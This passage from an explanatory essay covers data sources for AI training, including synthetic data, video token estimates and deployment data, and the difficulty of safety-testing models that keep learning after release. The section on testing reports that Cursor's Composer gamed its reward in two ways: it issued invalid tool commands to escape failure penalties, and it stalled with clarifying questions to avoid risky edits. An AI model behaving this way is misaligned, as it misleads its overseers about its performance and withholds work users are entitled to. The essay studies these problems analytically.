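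This is a strong objection to simulating a customer or a kitchen, but a much weaker one in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. The Next Web also reports that Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and that Nvidia has released about 10 trillion. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output got worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and others later found that this happened when synthetic data replaced human data, but not when it was added to human data.

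Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, wants algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*. That would ease the privacy problem, since a company wouldn't have to keep its users' records. Oak Lab also aims to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, which would save compute. Both are still only goals, and nearly all the successful methods for language models need stored examples or a great deal of generated text.

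Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, combines the two approaches. A model that encountered a real problem would build a simulation of it to practise in. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice human after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one, so it needed little real experience but much more computation.

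### How much video would replace the text

The number of tokens in the world's stock of video depends on how a model reads it. If a model uses 256 tokens a frame, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens at one frame a second and 22 million at 24 frames a second. The next table shows how much material would match the 300 trillion tokens of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. For speech, it assumes 150 words a minute and four tokens for every three words.

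| Material | Amount that makes 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Images | 1.2 trillion images |
| Video, one frame a second | 325 million hours |
| Video, 24 frames a second | 14 million hours |
| Transcribed speech | 25 billion hours |

If a video site received 500 hours of footage a minute, a year of uploads would come to about 260 million hours, or 240 trillion tokens at one frame a second. By that count, video could easily match the stock of text. But even if people talked throughout every video, the transcripts would add only about 3 trillion tokens.

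A language model probably learns much less from a raw token of video than from a token of text. Consecutive frames are often almost identical, and much of what changes, such as leaves moving in the wind, is hard to predict and of little use. People write text to explain something, so they leave out most of the irrelevant detail. In an hour-long lecture filmed at one frame a second, the pictures make up about 77 times as many tokens as the words, so training on them would take about 77 times as much compute as training on the words, even if the slides hardly changed.

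A better encoder could skip the repeated parts, though it would take compute to run and might discard something important. Even documents with images were a poor substitute for plain text in the experiments by Wu's team, and most of the benefit from those documents seems to have come from their words.

Video is more promising for skills that text describes badly, such as folding laundry or finding a button on a screen. Forethought distinguishes between having no data that shows a skill and running short of more data like what already exists. The recordings it proposes would help with the first problem. A thousand people working 160 hours a month would produce about 590 billion tokens for each job, and 500 jobs would produce about as many tokens as all public text. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a small part of that.

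### Whether either source saves compute

Deployment data saves some compute in reinforcement learning, where a lab normally has to generate attempts before training on them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it about 6, so using attempts that customers have already paid for would save up to a quarter of the total. The saving is smaller if the lab needs several attempts at the same task, because a user usually requests a task only once.

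No lab could train on everything its models process, though. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running a model. If a lab uses 30 to 50 per cent of its compute to run models, a single training pass over all that material would therefore take 90 to 150 per cent of its compute. The real share would be somewhat lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to select a small part of its deployment data, and selecting well requires reliable feedback, which Kongsilp's models lacked. Jackson and colleagues say that even their method needs large batches because the signal is noisy.

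Video and dreaming mostly make up for a shortage of data by using more compute. That is worthwhile for a lab with spare chips and no new text. It does little for a lab short of both compute and data, unless models can learn something from the new data that they couldn't learn from any amount of text.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually run safety tests on one fixed set of weights, then release it. If the weights change every five hours, as Composer's can, a two-week safety evaluation will describe a model about 67 versions old by the time it finishes. Yejin Choi warns that earlier safety tests may no longer hold, because a model that keeps learning after release breaks a basic rule of the field against mixing training and testing. Transformer quotes her as saying that machine learning students learn to regard such mixing as "almost a sin".

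Composer has already changed in ways its developers didn't intend. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Later it started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second problem through monitoring and corrected the rewards for both. They also test each version for worse performance before release, but they don't describe testing for unsafe behaviour.

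Kongsilp's longest experiment shows how quickly a good test result can go out of date. Five models judged their own attempts with the help of users' comments. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, had fallen back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. These scores measure shopping performance, not safety, but a developer who tested the models only in the first week would have been badly misled about how they would perform later.

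*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures how far a model's safe behaviour weakens as it learns a series of tasks, and aims to keep this "alignment drift" below a set tolerance at every step. It selects training examples by the size of their gradients, which indicate how much each example would change the model's weights. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary instructions left it about as robust as the original when the examples had moderate gradients. A lab could use such a measure of drift to block an update, but only for the kinds of harm the measure covers.

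Robots make repeated testing harder. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that each update to a robot's model could weaken safe behaviour without anyone noticing until an accident, and that there are too many possible situations to retest them all. If a whole fleet runs the same version, every robot could make the same mistake.

Freezing the weights doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that the behaviour of groups of agents can degrade over long interactions without any training, because each agent's output goes into a shared memory that influences the next output. Safety-testing a model with an empty memory may therefore reveal little about how it will behave after accumulating six months of notes.

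Before release, a developer could also test how a model learns by putting many copies through months of simulated use and checking each one along the way. Some of the simulated users should be malicious. Kongsilp's 127 runs, some covering a simulated year, took only about 1,300 hours on small chips. The same exercise with a frontier model would take far more compute and would still depend on the simulated users behaving like real ones.
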